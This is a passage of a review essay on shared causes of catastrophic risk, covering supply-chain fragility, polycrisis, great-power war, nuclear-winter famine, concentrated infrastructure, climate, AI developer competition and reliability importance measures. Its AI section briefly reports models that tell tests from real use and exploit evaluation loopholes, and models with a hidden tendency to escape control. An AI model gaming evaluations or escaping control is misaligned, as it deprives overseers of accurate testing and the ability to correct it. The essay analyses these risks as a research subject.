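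Manheim begins with a system that needs all of its N components. If component i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the system fails with probability

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − F_N)

A traditional farm needed a family to run it, draft animals and a blacksmith. If each had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the farm would have about a 3% chance of failing. A modern farm may also need satellite positioning, computer chips, remote servers and specialized staff. If it had 50 such inputs, each impossible to replace and with the same 1% chance of failing, the farm's chance of failing would be 39%.

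This calculation overstates the danger if farmers can find substitutes. It also does not explain a global collapse, which would require many farms and other systems to fail together. Manheim acknowledges that this is extremely unlikely if they fail independently, so the hypothesis depends on either cascades or a shared point of failure.

Firms may not know that they depend on the same suppliers. Carmakers that had tried to protect their supply chains discovered in 2011 that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from one factory, which the Japanese tsunami had shut down. Manheim also cites research on consumer goods, health care and manufacturing firms, in which 12% to 13% of direct suppliers relied on the same suppliers further up the chain. Competing products can also share a design. The Spectre security flaw affected processors from different makers because they all saved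 time by starting work on instructions before knowing whether a program would need them.

Manheim argues that markets will not correct this. A company can lose only what it has, so it has little reason to pay for protection against the further losses its failure would cause others. Moderate precautions can even increase the danger, because they make failures rarer, which gives people time to build more complicated systems before the next one. By then they may have scrapped the older machines and lost the workers who knew how to use them.

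Manheim says the hypothesis could be wrong if new technology makes critical systems more robust, growing wealth makes backups cheap, or engineers become good at finding hidden weaknesses. Engineers already design computer networks to tolerate many faults, though Manheim replies that these networks tolerate only the faults their designers expected. The historical examples show that firms can share a supplier without knowing it, but a shortage of metallic paint is far less severe than a collapse of civilization. Manheim considers the risk "likely not yet critical" and gives no estimate of how quickly it is growing.

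### Stresses, triggers and polycrisis

Timing is central to the Cascade Institute's model of slow stresses and sudden triggers, but the frameworks discussed so far barely cover it. Lawrence, Shipman and Collins apply the model to COVID-19. The trigger was a virus that jumped to humans and spread. The stresses included growing contact between people and animals, fast global transport, and hospitals in poor condition. Health systems have since returned roughly to where they were, but exhausted workers and misinformation about vaccines are new stresses.

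The report identifies 14 stresses on nine global systems, including food, energy, health and world order. Climate heating, for example, affects food, health, infrastructure and the economy as well as the climate and ecosystems. Two of these systems may therefore be in crisis at the same time even if neither affects the other.

*Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) calls such a shared influence a common stress. Crises can also become connected through cascades, which the paper calls domino effects, and through feedbacks between systems. For example, economic turmoil might help authoritarian nationalists win power, and their governments might then abandon the cooperation that would restore the economy. A global polycrisis occurs when crises in several global systems become entangled and seriously damage humanity's prospects. The philosopher Edgar Morin and the writer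 Anne Brigitte Kern coined "polycrisis" in the 1990s, and the word became fashionable after the World Economic Forum's 2023 meeting in Davos.

Critics of the term "polycrisis" object that the world has had overlapping crises before and does not need a new word for them. This is a reasonable complaint about loose uses of the term, which can describe any bad year. The stricter definition requires causal links between crises, so anyone using it has to show that, for example, a war and a food shortage are connected and not just coincidental. A polycrisis that meets this definition can still be far less severe than an existential catastrophe.

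Lawrence, Shipman and Collins warn against focusing on triggers. During Canada's record wildfires in 2023, several politicians blamed lightning and campfires and ignored the stresses that had made the fires so destructive. They argue that if a system keeps getting weaker, some trigger will almost inevitably arrive. This argument is strongest when many triggers could do the same damage. If a system has 20 equally common triggers, eliminating one prevents 5% of its crises, while making the system half as likely to succumb to each prevents 50%. But few events could plausibly kill everyone, and some of them, such as a nuclear launch, need someone's permission, so controlling the trigger may matter most in those cases.

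### The case for taking hazards one at a time

Asteroids show how well the traditional approach can work. Astronomers can count them, calculate their orbits and estimate how often one of a given size will strike. Scientists understand well how an impact causes harm, and a space agency can take responsibility for preventing it. In 2022 NASA tested a defense by crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measuring how much the asteroid's orbit changed.

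Nobody can do the same for "political-institutional decay", one of the Cascade Institute's 14 stresses. The institute suggests indicators for tracking each stress, but a survey showing that people distrust their government does not give the probability of extinction. No agency is responsible for the problem, either. If a report concludes that everything is connected, officials who read it can reasonably assume that the solution is someone else's job.

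Some hazards would overwhelm any society, however well run. Liu and colleagues give the example of a physics experiment that makes Earth's surroundings uninhabitable. They concede that people can manage such hazards only by confronting them directly. Their emphasis on vulnerability applies to disasters that a stronger society could survive.

### What separate assessments miss

Even careful specialists can overlook a stress that slightly increases many risks. Suppose humanity faces ten independent risks of 1% each, and declining international trust raises each to 1.2%. A specialist in any one of them might dismiss the change as smaller than the error in the estimate. But the total risk rises from 9.6% to 11.4%, an increase of 1.8 percentage points. Eliminating one risk would lower the total by only about one point.

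A specialist may also recommend a remedy that makes other risks worse. Liu and colleagues consider AI surveillance. An assessment of biological risk alone would include only the benefit, which is that surveillance could help the authorities catch someone engineering a pandemic. But it could also help a totalitarian government identify its opponents. If it revealed where a nuclear power hides its missiles, that country might fear losing them in a surprise attack, which would make deterrence less stable.

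Researchers need to study risks both individually and as a system. In the ten-risk example, they have to study each risk's mechanism to learn that declining trust raises it by 0.2 points rather than 0.002. Systemic frameworks can help them decide where to look for shared causes, but most of the frameworks above contain no estimates of how strong those causes are.

### Do nearly all the risks have one root?

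Civilization Emerging, a website about threats to civilization, makes the much stronger claim that almost all catastrophic risks come from shared "generator functions", or processes that keep producing new dangers. Its examples include short-term decision-making, perverse incentives, and win-lose competition combined with rapidly improving technology. It states that people might slow individual risks with huge investments, but that catastrophe is inevitable while these processes continue.

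A country that gives up a dangerous weapon may fall behind its rivals, and so may a company that stops to test its AI. Each can see that the race endangers everyone and still conclude that dropping out alone would achieve nothing. Companies and states that take such risks may also grow faster than cautious ones and so become more common.

But the same website lists volcanoes, asteroids and solar storms among the risks, and rivalry between people does not cause any of these. A defender could reply that rivalry keeps governments from preparing for them. That may be true, but it would make rivalry a common obstacle to protection rather than a common cause of the risks. The examples also describe several different problems, since a world government with no rivals could still make short-sighted decisions. Manheim credits the futurist Daniel Schmachtenberger with a two-part version of the thesis,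 in which one process is rivalry with powerful technology and the other is growing complexity and fragility.

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. If technology keeps advancing, he suggests, people will at some point gain abilities that make devastation extremely likely unless civilization leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited power to police their own populations, countries have limited means of solving global problems together, and people have such varied motives that some would act destructively.

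Bostrom's hypothesis concerns a shared lack of protection against risks that may have different causes. Manheim argues that it leaves out fragility. Better policing and less varied motives would not stop well-meaning companies from building systems that collapse together, although effective global governance might help.

The hypothesis is hard to test because "at some point" has no deadline. A good record so far gives only weak reassurance about a long future. Suppose every invention had an independent 0.3% chance of being a black ball. A civilization would have a 5% chance of drawing 1,000 harmless ones in a row, so such a record would not rule out that rate with much confidence. At the same rate, the next 1,000 inventions would have a 95% chance of including at least one black ball.

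The single-root thesis is easier to test if researchers measure rivalry separately from the disasters it is supposed to cause. Otherwise they could cite any catastrophe as proof that rivalry was too strong. If the thesis is right, risks with little else in common should all fall when rivalry eases, and treating hazards one by one should not work for long while rivalry continues.

Two historical cases count against the second prediction. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox by 1980, and both signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which countries have phased out most of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Neither success required an end to great-power competition. These cases are weaker evidence if the problems were unusually cheap to solve. The protocol may also have worked by restricting trade with countries that stayed out,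 which changed their incentives. If so, people can change the incentives behind one hazard without first transforming the whole system.

Evidence about how a developer would act without competitors also matters. If it would still probably build an AI that escaped human control, because alignment is technically hard, then rivalry is not the root of that risk. If it would take enough time to solve alignment, the thesis is much more plausible. On current evidence, rivalry is a plausible risk factor for many dangers that people create, but a poor explanation for the rest.

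### AI as a source of many smaller harms

Arguments about AI often concern a single decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing power. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts this with accumulative risk, in which many lesser harms from AI gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Adam Bales has proposed a related model based on polycrisis. In 2018, Liu and colleagues similarly worried that unemployment, cyberattacks and propaganda could make the public so distrustful that governments would pass rushed laws or stop cooperating. This would also leave humanity less able to deal with other risks. The Cascade Institute now includes the spread of AI among its 14 stresses.

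How much harm accumulates depends on how quickly society repairs it. Suppose AI does two units of damage each year and society repairs 20% of the existing damage. The total levels off at 2 / 0.2, or 10 units. If society repairs only 5% a year, it levels off at 40. If an ordinary shock becomes catastrophic once the damage reaches 30 units, only the second society ever becomes vulnerable. A list of current harms from AI is therefore weak evidence for accumulative risk by itself. Better evidence would be that AI is damaging the institutions that make repairs, such as courts, the press and scientific research, faster than they can recover. To show an existential risk, a researcher would also need to explain why the collapse would be permanent.

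*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes four ways a catastrophe could start: an AI pursues the wrong goals, people misuse an AI, an organization fails to manage one safely, or competition leads developers to deploy systems too early. These need not share causes or respond to the same safeguards, which counts against tracing all AI risk to a single cause. They can still interact, and if important institutions come to depend on the same models or infrastructure, local errors may become correlated failures.

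For each pathway, Sienicki and Sienicki ask why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail, since a financial collapse or a regional war would leave many people alive. Humanity could also lose control without any sudden disaster, by handing more and more decisions to AI until nobody could realistically take them back.

They treat preventing a catastrophe and recovering from one as separate steps, but note that the same institutions may support both, as in the earlier example of international cooperation. They do not estimate probabilities, so their analysis cannot show how much of the risk from AI comes from shared weaknesses.

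### "Systemic risk" in EU law

The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" differently, as a danger specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models. It must be able to significantly affect the EU's market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and to spread widely through products built on the models. As adopted in 2024, the act presumes that a model is this capable if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

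A model that could help one person make a biological weapon might pose a systemic risk under this definition, even if it had no effect on how other systems depend on each other. If thousands of small models shared a flaw and failed on the same day, that would be a systemic risk in the financial sense, but the act's rules on systemic risk might not apply to any of them.

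## Evidence on proposed shared factors

Proposing that war or climate change contributes to several kinds of catastrophe is much easier than showing that it does. Some proposed links rest on measurements, such as counts of deaths or failed computers. Others rest on models, whose results depend on their assumptions, and many rest only on argument. Even when a factor's effect on flights, prices or harvests is well measured, its effect on humanity's chances of survival may not have been measured at all.

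Great-power conflict, the food supply, concentrated infrastructure, climate change and competition between AI developers are prominent candidates. The evidence for them varies widely.

### What experts expect to escalate

For *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing published by the United Nations disaster risk office, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) asked specialists which hazards could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe. The 302 hazards came from a catalog that the office had compiled with the International Science Council. The researchers used 254 of the responses and ranked the hazards by how far respondents agreed. All 26 people who gave a view on international armed conflict thought it could escalate, while 38 thought flash floods could and 39 did not.

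The ten hazards with the highest agreement were:

- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics
- antimicrobial resistance
- harmful algal blooms
- nuclear weapons and nuclear winter
- radiation
- infrastructure disruption
- failures of internet-connected devices
- international armed conflict
- environmental damage from conflict

One war could involve at least four of the hazards in the catalog: the conflict itself, nuclear winter, radiation, and environmental damage. Respondents also named climate change and AI, which were not in the catalog. Stauffer and colleagues treat both as drivers that could worsen many other hazards.

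The ranking excluded hazards with fewer than five responses, but it would still place five votes out of five above 60 out of 61. If the respondents were a random sample of experts, 26 votes out of 26 would be strong evidence that at least 89% of all experts agreed, while five out of five would be equally strong evidence only that at least 55% did. The published percentages are for hazards, not the links between them, and they combine global with existential catastrophe.

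Some of the ten seem out of place. For example, the briefing describes algal blooms that kill fish, poison seafood and ruin fish farms, but it doesn't explain how they could kill 10% of humanity, its threshold for a global catastrophe. For comparison, by its estimate, COVID-19 killed about 0.1% of humanity.

Other groups of experts choose differently, though conflict is usually near the top. *What could go wrong?* (2025), a review of such lists, reports that 900 respondents to a World Economic Forum survey ranked armed conflict between states as the leading risk for 2025. Britain's defense ministry judged competition between global powers the most important influence on the world up to 2055, and AI the most uncertain.

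### Great-power conflict

Tension between great powers could raise existential risk even without a war, by discouraging cooperation and speeding up weapons programs. A war could kill almost everyone, or leave the survivors under a permanent tyranny or too weak to cope with the next disaster.

A 2022 model gives probabilities for most of these routes. It covers the United States, China, India and Russia, and puts the chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers by 2100 at about 35%, the chance of a war deadlier than World War II at about 10%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe due to great-power war at 1% to 2%.

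More than 99% of the modeled risk comes from weapons that nobody has invented yet. The author thought such weapons more likely than not to appear this century, and then estimated two further steps:

| Step | Without a great-power war | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses the new weapons | 5–30% | 30–70% |
| Their use causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

These ranges are personal judgments, and they are very wide. For a world at war, multiplying the ranges for the two steps gives 0.15% to 17.5%.

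The table also implies that some of the danger would remain without a war. For example, suppose the weapons have a 60% chance of being invented, and the two steps have probabilities of 15% and 3% without a war and 50% and 5% with one. The risk over the century is then 0.27% without a great-power war and 1.5% with one. A 35% chance of war adds 0.35 × (1.5 − 0.27), or about 0.43 percentage points. Preventing the war would remove this added risk but leave the 0.27%.

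The other routes contribute little. The author first estimated that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would have an 11% chance of causing a severe nuclear winter, then lowered this to about 5% because the underlying science is disputed. The author put the chance of a permanent tyranny after a war at one in 10,000, multiplying a 1% chance of a worldwide totalitarian takeover by a 1% chance that it would last forever. The chance that a second disaster would destroy a world weakened by war was also about one in 10,000.

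The model leaves out the effect of tension on cooperation because the author was too unsure of its size. This gap is serious because lost cooperation is the most obvious way for conflict to raise risks unrelated to weapons. Tension could also reduce risk, since rival blocs may adopt different policies, so that one bad decision does not harm everyone, and military research also produces defenses.

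Several academics the author consulted disliked the model. They pointed out that it lacked feedback, such as new weapons making countries more hostile, and that it omitted smaller states, which can build dangerous weapons themselves or draw larger powers into a war.

A reader disputed the low estimate for a second disaster. The author had argued that societies recover quickly from war, citing research that found heavily bombed parts of Vietnam were no poorer than the rest of the country 27 years later. The reader replied that even a century of recovery could be dangerous if humanity faced decisive choices about technology during that time. The author conceded that this was a fair challenge to an assumption behind the estimate.

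History provides better evidence that rivalry drives military build-ups than that war could cause extinction. At the height of World War II, Germany and the Soviet Union each devoted about three-quarters of their economies to fighting. The world's stock of nuclear warheads peaked at more than 70,000 in the 1980s and has since fallen to about 12,500, according to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025). This rise and fall is consistent with rivalry driving weapons building, though it comes from a single rivalry. World War II killed about 3% of humanity, and the effect of the two world wars is hard to see on a graph of world population. For war to cause extinction, it would therefore need weapons or side effects that no past war has had.

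### Food supply

Nuclear war is the main example of such a side effect. Burning cities could send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years. In 2022, climate and crop scientists modeled the resulting famine for wars of different sizes:

| Soot (million tonnes) | Warheads used on cities | People killed directly | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
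| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The two smaller wars are between India and Pakistan, and the largest is between Russia and the United States and its allies. In each war, famine threatens at least nine times as many people as the bombs kill. The figures are for a scenario in which international food trade stops and people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock.

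Researchers have measured some of the early steps in this chain. Large wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–2020 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and made it rise further, as the models predict for smoke from burning cities. But those fires produced at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, 250 times less than the smallest war in the table and 7,500 times less than the largest. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that another team of modelers expects a nuclear war to produce less soot than in these scenarios and to have milder effects.

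Like nuclear war, a supervolcanic eruption or a large asteroid impact could darken the sky. *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) cites annual probabilities of about 1% for nuclear war, 0.01% for a supervolcanic eruption and 0.0001% for a large impact. Even if only one nuclear war in 20 blocked enough sunlight to matter, nuclear war would account for more than 80% of the combined probability. Most of the risk at a step shared by several disasters can therefore come from one of them.

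Less extreme eruptions are much more common. Stauffer and colleagues put the chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or more at one in six per century, and cite estimates that it could reduce the world's food supply by the amount that 1 billion to 2.9 billion people eat. Tambora, in Indonesia, had an eruption of this size in 1815. It caused frosts and crop failures as far away as Europe, and famine followed, but civilization survived.

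Harvests can also fail in several regions at once without any loss of sunlight. According to Rivers and colleagues, global food production over the past century has never fallen more than a few percent below expectations. They calculate that the world now produces about 116% of the calories people need at a minimum, so production would have to fall by about 14% before there was too little for everyone. But food is distributed unevenly, and more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020, when there was enough for everyone. Ordinary harvest failures are a well-documented cause of hunger, but none on record has come close to causing a worldwide shortage.

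#### How far adaptation could help

Rivers and colleagues modeled the largest war in the table to find out how many people the world could still feed. With no trade and no adaptation, it could provide 2,100 calories a day to only 15% of the population in the worst month. They then added measures step by step:

| Measures, each added to those above | Share of needs met without food trade | Share met with food trade |
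|---|---|---|
| Less waste; animal feed and biofuel crops diverted to people | 29% | 52% |
| Rationing; people fed before animals | 51% | 69% |
| New food sources | 68% | 109% |

The new sources include seaweed, greenhouses, cold-tolerant crops, sugar made from plant fiber in converted paper mills, and protein from microbes that feed on natural gas. They add 17 percentage points without trade and 40 with it, because trade lets countries that can produce a surplus feed the others.

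This makes the result sensitive to a shared cause. The war that blocked the sun might also end the trade that the 109% depends on, and countries have restricted food exports during much smaller shocks. In the model, Nigeria has small reserves and a late harvest, so without trade many people there would starve before the new foods arrived.

Rivers and colleagues, most of whom work for an organization that plans for such famines, describe their analysis as a best case. It leaves out continued fighting, financial collapse, frozen water pipes and the loss of trade in fertilizer and seeds.

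Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, used a network model to estimate how lower harvests would affect trade. They estimated that many countries would lose 50% to 100% of their food imports after a severe loss of sunlight. Most countries would lose 25% to 50% after a worldwide loss of infrastructure, which a solar storm or a pandemic might cause.

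The most optimistic finding comes from *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025), which examines whether the United States could switch to factory-made food if farming failed completely. It concludes that the country could probably build enough factories before its food stocks ran out, even with no warning and with stocks at their lowest point of the year, though people would need some other foods or supplements for complete nutrition. This assumes that current manufacturing capacity, infrastructure and supply chains survive, so the conclusion might hold for a crop disease but not for a nuclear war that destroyed American cities.

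The food supply is a strong candidate for a shared factor because several disasters would clearly cause harm by disrupting it. The number of deaths is much less certain because it depends on the amount of soot, which is disputed, and on whether countries would keep trading.

### Concentrated infrastructure

Small disasters can have large effects if they strike where trade and communications converge. The best-known case is the 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland, whose ash closed European airspace. It cost the world economy about $5 billion, according to *Global Catastrophic Risk From Low Magnitude Volcanic Eruptions* (Mani, Tzachor and Cole, 2024). The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines was 100 times larger but cost only about $740 million in 2021 dollars.

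Mani and colleagues identify seven "pinch points" where moderate volcanic eruptions could disrupt important systems. One is the strait between Taiwan and the Philippines, which at least 17 undersea cables cross. In 2006 an earthquake there set off underwater landslides that cut nine cables. Hong Kong lost up to 80% of its communications capacity, and eleven ships took 49 days to repair the cables. Another pinch point is the Strait of Malacca, through which 40% of world trade passes.

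The cables and the closed airspace are measured cases, but for larger eruptions Mani and colleagues rely on models. In one model, a major eruption of Mount Merapi in Indonesia could reduce world output by up to $2.5 trillion over five years, counting only disrupted flights. For Mount Rainier in the United States, the figure is up to $7.6 trillion. A loss of that size would be a severe economic shock, but it is less than 2% of world output over five years.

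The economic cost of an eruption is also a poor guide to how many people it kills. Pinatubo killed hundreds of people, while the far more expensive Icelandic eruption killed nobody directly. Mani and colleagues show convincingly that concentration can turn a local event into a global disruption. They call this a global catastrophic risk, but they trace its effects only to lost trade, communications and output, not to mass death.

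#### Shared software

Computers in different places can fail together if they run the same software. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. The computers crashed, and many would not restart until someone repaired them by hand. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines failed. This was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but it included many that airlines, hospitals and banks relied on.

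Each computer received the same bad update file from CrowdStrike and did not infect the others, so the outage was a common-cause failure instead of a cascade. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but some companies took days to recover.

An outage at Amazon's cloud service in October 2025 combined a shared cause with a cascade. A fault in the system that manages internet addresses made a database service in Virginia unreachable. Other Amazon services that depended on the database then failed, along with apps and websites run by otherwise unconnected companies. A month later Cloudflare, which delivers and protects traffic for many websites, had an outage after its software received a configuration file too large for it to handle. The outage affected ChatGPT and the social network X, among other services. Amazon and Cloudflare restored service within a day.

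These outages are direct evidence that unrelated organizations can fail together because they share a supplier. They also show how quickly engineers can recover when electricity, telephones and staff are unaffected, but not how long recovery would take if those were disrupted too.

AI depends heavily on a few suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide well over half of the world's cloud computing, and leading AI developers rent from them. Nvidia, Google and Amazon design competing AI chips, but all three rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. Mani and colleagues report that TSMC produces more than 90% of the most advanced chips, and that a volcanic complex near Taipei could disrupt its power and transport. An eruption there could delay several AI developers at once. That would harm the economy but might also give safety researchers more time, so it is unclear whether it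 would raise or lower existential risk.

### Climate change

Heat alone is unlikely to kill everyone. In 2021, researchers at CSER reviewed estimates that heat stress could become a serious threat to survival in some regions after about 7 °C of warming, and for most people after 11 °C. They argued that studies should pay more attention to indirect effects, including feedback loops they called "global systems death spirals". For example, damaged ecosystems might reduce harvests, hunger might weaken governments, and weak governments might fail to protect the remaining ecosystems.

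They presented this as a framework for further research and acknowledged that nobody had yet described a clear and credible mechanism by which climate change would cause a global catastrophe. Each link in the spiral is plausible, but without estimates of the links' strength, it is unclear whether a shock would grow with each turn or die out.

Critics thought the researchers had overstated the danger to food. They cited projections that crop yields will rise by 25% to 150% by 2050, compared with climate losses of up to 20% for major crops at 5 °C of warming. A 20% loss would cancel a 25% rise (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), but yields would still double after a 150% rise. Warming of 5 °C by 2050 is very unlikely, so this comparison favors the critics. One of the researchers replied that they were worried about sudden shocks and how these spread, not only about average yields. This distinction is fair because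 rising averages do not prevent a famine in an exceptionally bad year.

Later evidence on extreme warming is mixed. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has narrowed its likely range of warming to 2.5–4 °C for a doubling of carbon dioxide. This makes the most extreme outcomes less probable. But in one model, some low clouds break up when carbon dioxide reaches about three times its present level, adding another 8 °C. The model's developers consider this result very uncertain.

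The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill judge the direct risk of extinction from climate change to be very low. Their view is compatible with that of Luke Kemp and colleagues, who call the worst cases "dangerously unexplored", partly because climate change might worsen other threats.

Stauffer and colleagues make the broadest claim for climate change as a shared factor. They write that it disrupts food systems, damages infrastructure and increases the probability and severity of pandemics and even volcanic eruptions, but they do not say by how much. Scientists have measured warming and its effects on heat waves and sea level, and they can model harvests, but the claim that these changes could lead to war, state failure and permanent collapse rests mainly on argument. An interrupted geoengineering program would provide a more definite route, though only if some other catastrophe stopped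 the program.

### Competition between AI developers

A developer that fears losing to a rival may release a model before testing it properly. This could increase the danger from both misuse and loss of control, even though the safeguards differ. Chin describes biological misuse as an intentional act by people with access to a capable model, and lists customer checks and better model security among the remedies. For dangers that come from the AI itself, the remedies include monitoring AI agents more closely and developing systems that do not act as agents. These measures all take time or money that a company in a race might prefer to spend on a better product.

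Even a modest cut in testing could substantially raise the chance of releasing a dangerous model. In a hypothetical example, 10% of new models could help someone build a biological weapon and, independently, 10% have a hidden tendency to escape control. Thorough tests catch 80% of models with the first problem and 50% of those with the second, while hurried tests catch 50% and 20%. The chance of releasing a model with at least one undetected problem is 6.9% after thorough tests and 12.6% after hurried ones. Real figures would be hard to obtain.

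Evidence published in 2026 only partly supports this argument. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risks were still voluntary. Competition could easily erode voluntary measures, because a company can usually drop them without breaking the law. But 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Several also released new models with extra safeguards that year, because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They added these safeguards while competing with one another, so competition had not eliminated their safety efforts.

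Neither fact shows what the companies would have done without rivals. A company may also publish a framework and still rush its tests. Better evidence would come from records of how long each developer tested its models, and whether it tested for less time when a rival was about to release a model. Researchers would then have to show that shorter tests missed more problems.

They would also have to rule out another explanation for poor testing. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. This could happen even at a careful company with no rivals. This weakness in testing is itself a shared cause of failure, because it could hide both a model's ability to make weapons and its tendency to resist control.

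Competition may also share causes with the other factors. For example, governments that expect a war have a reason to hurry their own AI developers. Competition plausibly weakens safety effort, but the evidence does not yet show how much it has increased any catastrophic risk.

### From mass death to extinction

Even the worst modeled famine would leave more than a billion people alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins call total extinction "a very high bar", even for several disasters combined. They cite an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas after Europeans arrived, and descendants of the survivors still live there. They also suggest that the greatest direct risk of extinction may come from technologies that do not exist yet, which have no past cases to study.

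The survivors of a catastrophe might still die out. In one calculation, only 800,000 people remain, in 80 separate groups, each with a 90% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all 80 die out is 0.9⁸⁰, or about one in 4,600. This seems reassuring, but the calculation covers only fairly direct routes to extinction, not centuries of stagnation or a later disaster.

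The reassurance also depends on the groups' chances of survival being independent, but all 80 groups would face the same climate. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the climate stays so harsh that every group dies out, and a 50% chance that it recovers enough to give each group a 20% chance of surviving. Each group still has a 90% chance of dying out, as before, but the chance that all of them die out is now about 50%.

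## Choosing where to intervene

A factor that contributes to many risks is not always the best one to work on. It may be hard to change, thousands of people may already be working on it, and reducing it may make another risk worse. Engineers face a simpler version of this choice when they decide which parts of a plant to improve. They compare the parts using importance measures, which quantify how much the probability of the top event depends on each part.

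### Four importance measures

These measures can disagree, as they do in the war example. There, S is a great-power war, A and B are failures of nuclear and biological restraint, respectively, in such a war, and C is an unrelated disaster. The top event is T = (S AND A) OR (S AND B) OR C, with P(S) = 0.2, P(A) = P(B) = 0.1, P(C) = 0.01 and P(T) = 0.0476.

- Birnbaum importance is the probability of T if an event is certain, minus the probability of T if the event is impossible. For S, it is 0.198 − 0.010 = 0.188.
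- The share of risk removed is the fraction by which P(T) would fall if the event became impossible. For S, it is (0.0476 − 0.010) / 0.0476, or 79%.
- Risk achievement worth is the probability of T if the event is certain, divided by the present probability of T. For S, it is 0.198 / 0.0476, or 4.2.
- Fussell–Vesely importance is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing the event has occurred, given that T has. For S, it is 0.038 / 0.0476, or 80%.

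| Event | Birnbaum | Share of risk removed | Risk achievement worth | Fussell–Vesely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S (war) | 0.188 | 79% | 4.2 | 80% |
| A (nuclear restraint fails) | 0.178 | 37% | 4.4 | 42% |
| C (unrelated disaster) | 0.962 | 20% | 21 | 21% |

C comes first on two of these measures and last on the other two. Its Birnbaum importance is high because it causes a catastrophe by itself, while a war does so only if restraint also fails. Lowering the probability of C by one percentage point would lower the total risk by 0.96 points, compared with 0.19 points for S. But the probability of C is only 1%, compared with 20% for S, and Birnbaum importance does not depend on the event's own probability, as Rausand explains in *Component Importance*, a set of lecture slides on reliability. Multiplying an event's Birnbaum importance by its probability gives the fall in total risk from eliminating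 it, which is 0.96 points for C and 3.76 for S.

Each measure suits a different decision. PTC's software manual *Reliability Importance Analysis* recommends Birnbaum importance when the same effort would lower every event's probability by the same amount. The share of risk removed is the most that any improvement to a single node could achieve.

Risk achievement worth shows where neglect would do the most damage. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) recommends it for deciding what to maintain. For choosing improvements, it recommends risk reduction worth, which is the present risk divided by the risk without the event. This measure ranks events in the same order as the share of risk removed. In the war example, A (the failure of nuclear restraint) has a slightly higher risk achievement worth than S (war). If nuclear restraint were certain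 to fail, every war would be a catastrophe, but if war were certain, it would be a catastrophe only if some form of restraint failed. Preventing war would reduce the risk more than securing nuclear restraint, but letting nuclear restraint lapse would do slightly more harm than letting war become certain.

Fussell–Vesely importance is close to the share of risk that preventing an event would remove, but it also includes catastrophes that would have happened anyway. If a war leads to both nuclear and biological disaster, preventing only the nuclear disaster would not avert the catastrophe, yet that case still counts toward A's importance. This is why A has a Fussell–Vesely importance of 42%, although preventing it would remove only 37% of the risk. The gap can be much larger. Suppose a system fails when any two of its three components fail, and each component fails independently half the time.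 Each component has a Fussell–Vesely importance of 75%, but making one of them perfect would remove only 50% of the risk.

*Importance Assessment in PSA with Advanced Calculation Approaches* (Bäckström, Krcal and Wang, 2024) therefore recommends setting priorities by the share of risk removed, and using Fussell–Vesely only as a quick approximation. However, according to the NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, regulators and plant operators most often use Fussell–Vesely and risk achievement worth. They use these measures to sort equipment into categories when they cannot calculate how a new requirement would change the chance of an accident.

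Where a small improvement helps most also depends on whether catastrophe needs one failure or several. If either of two failures is enough, Rausand shows that a one-percentage-point improvement helps more in the less reliable component. If both are necessary, it helps more in the more reliable one. Suppose two independent safeguards fail 10% and 50% of the time, so that both fail 5% of the time. Reducing the better safeguard's failure rate from 10% to 9% lowers the chance that both fail to 4.5%, while reducing the worse one's from 50% to 49% lowers it only to 4.9%. In practice, a safeguard that already works well may be much harder to improve by another point.

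All these calculations assume that the basic events are independent. If two components share a cause of failure, the analyst has to decide whether eliminating one component's failures includes those from the shared cause. In the beta-factor example, two safeguards each fail 1% of the time, and one failure in ten comes from a cause that disables both. Preventing only the first safeguard's separate failures would remove about 7% of the risk that both fail, while preventing the shared cause would remove about 93%. Making the first safeguard immune to both kinds of failure would remove all of it. Bäckström and colleagues report that their software calculates the figure for separate failures, and that it is debatable whether it should include the shared ones.

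An importance measure also ranks only the nodes the analyst put in the model. A model that treats every step of an AI-assisted attack as independent has no node for the AI's general capability, so it cannot show how much that capability matters. Even so, Jackson and colleagues think building a model can help before anyone adds numbers, because it can reveal a bottleneck, a step an attacker cannot easily avoid.

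### Ord's measure of a risk factor

Great-power tension is not a component that either works or fails, and nobody can reduce it to zero. Ord measures the contribution of such a factor, F, as

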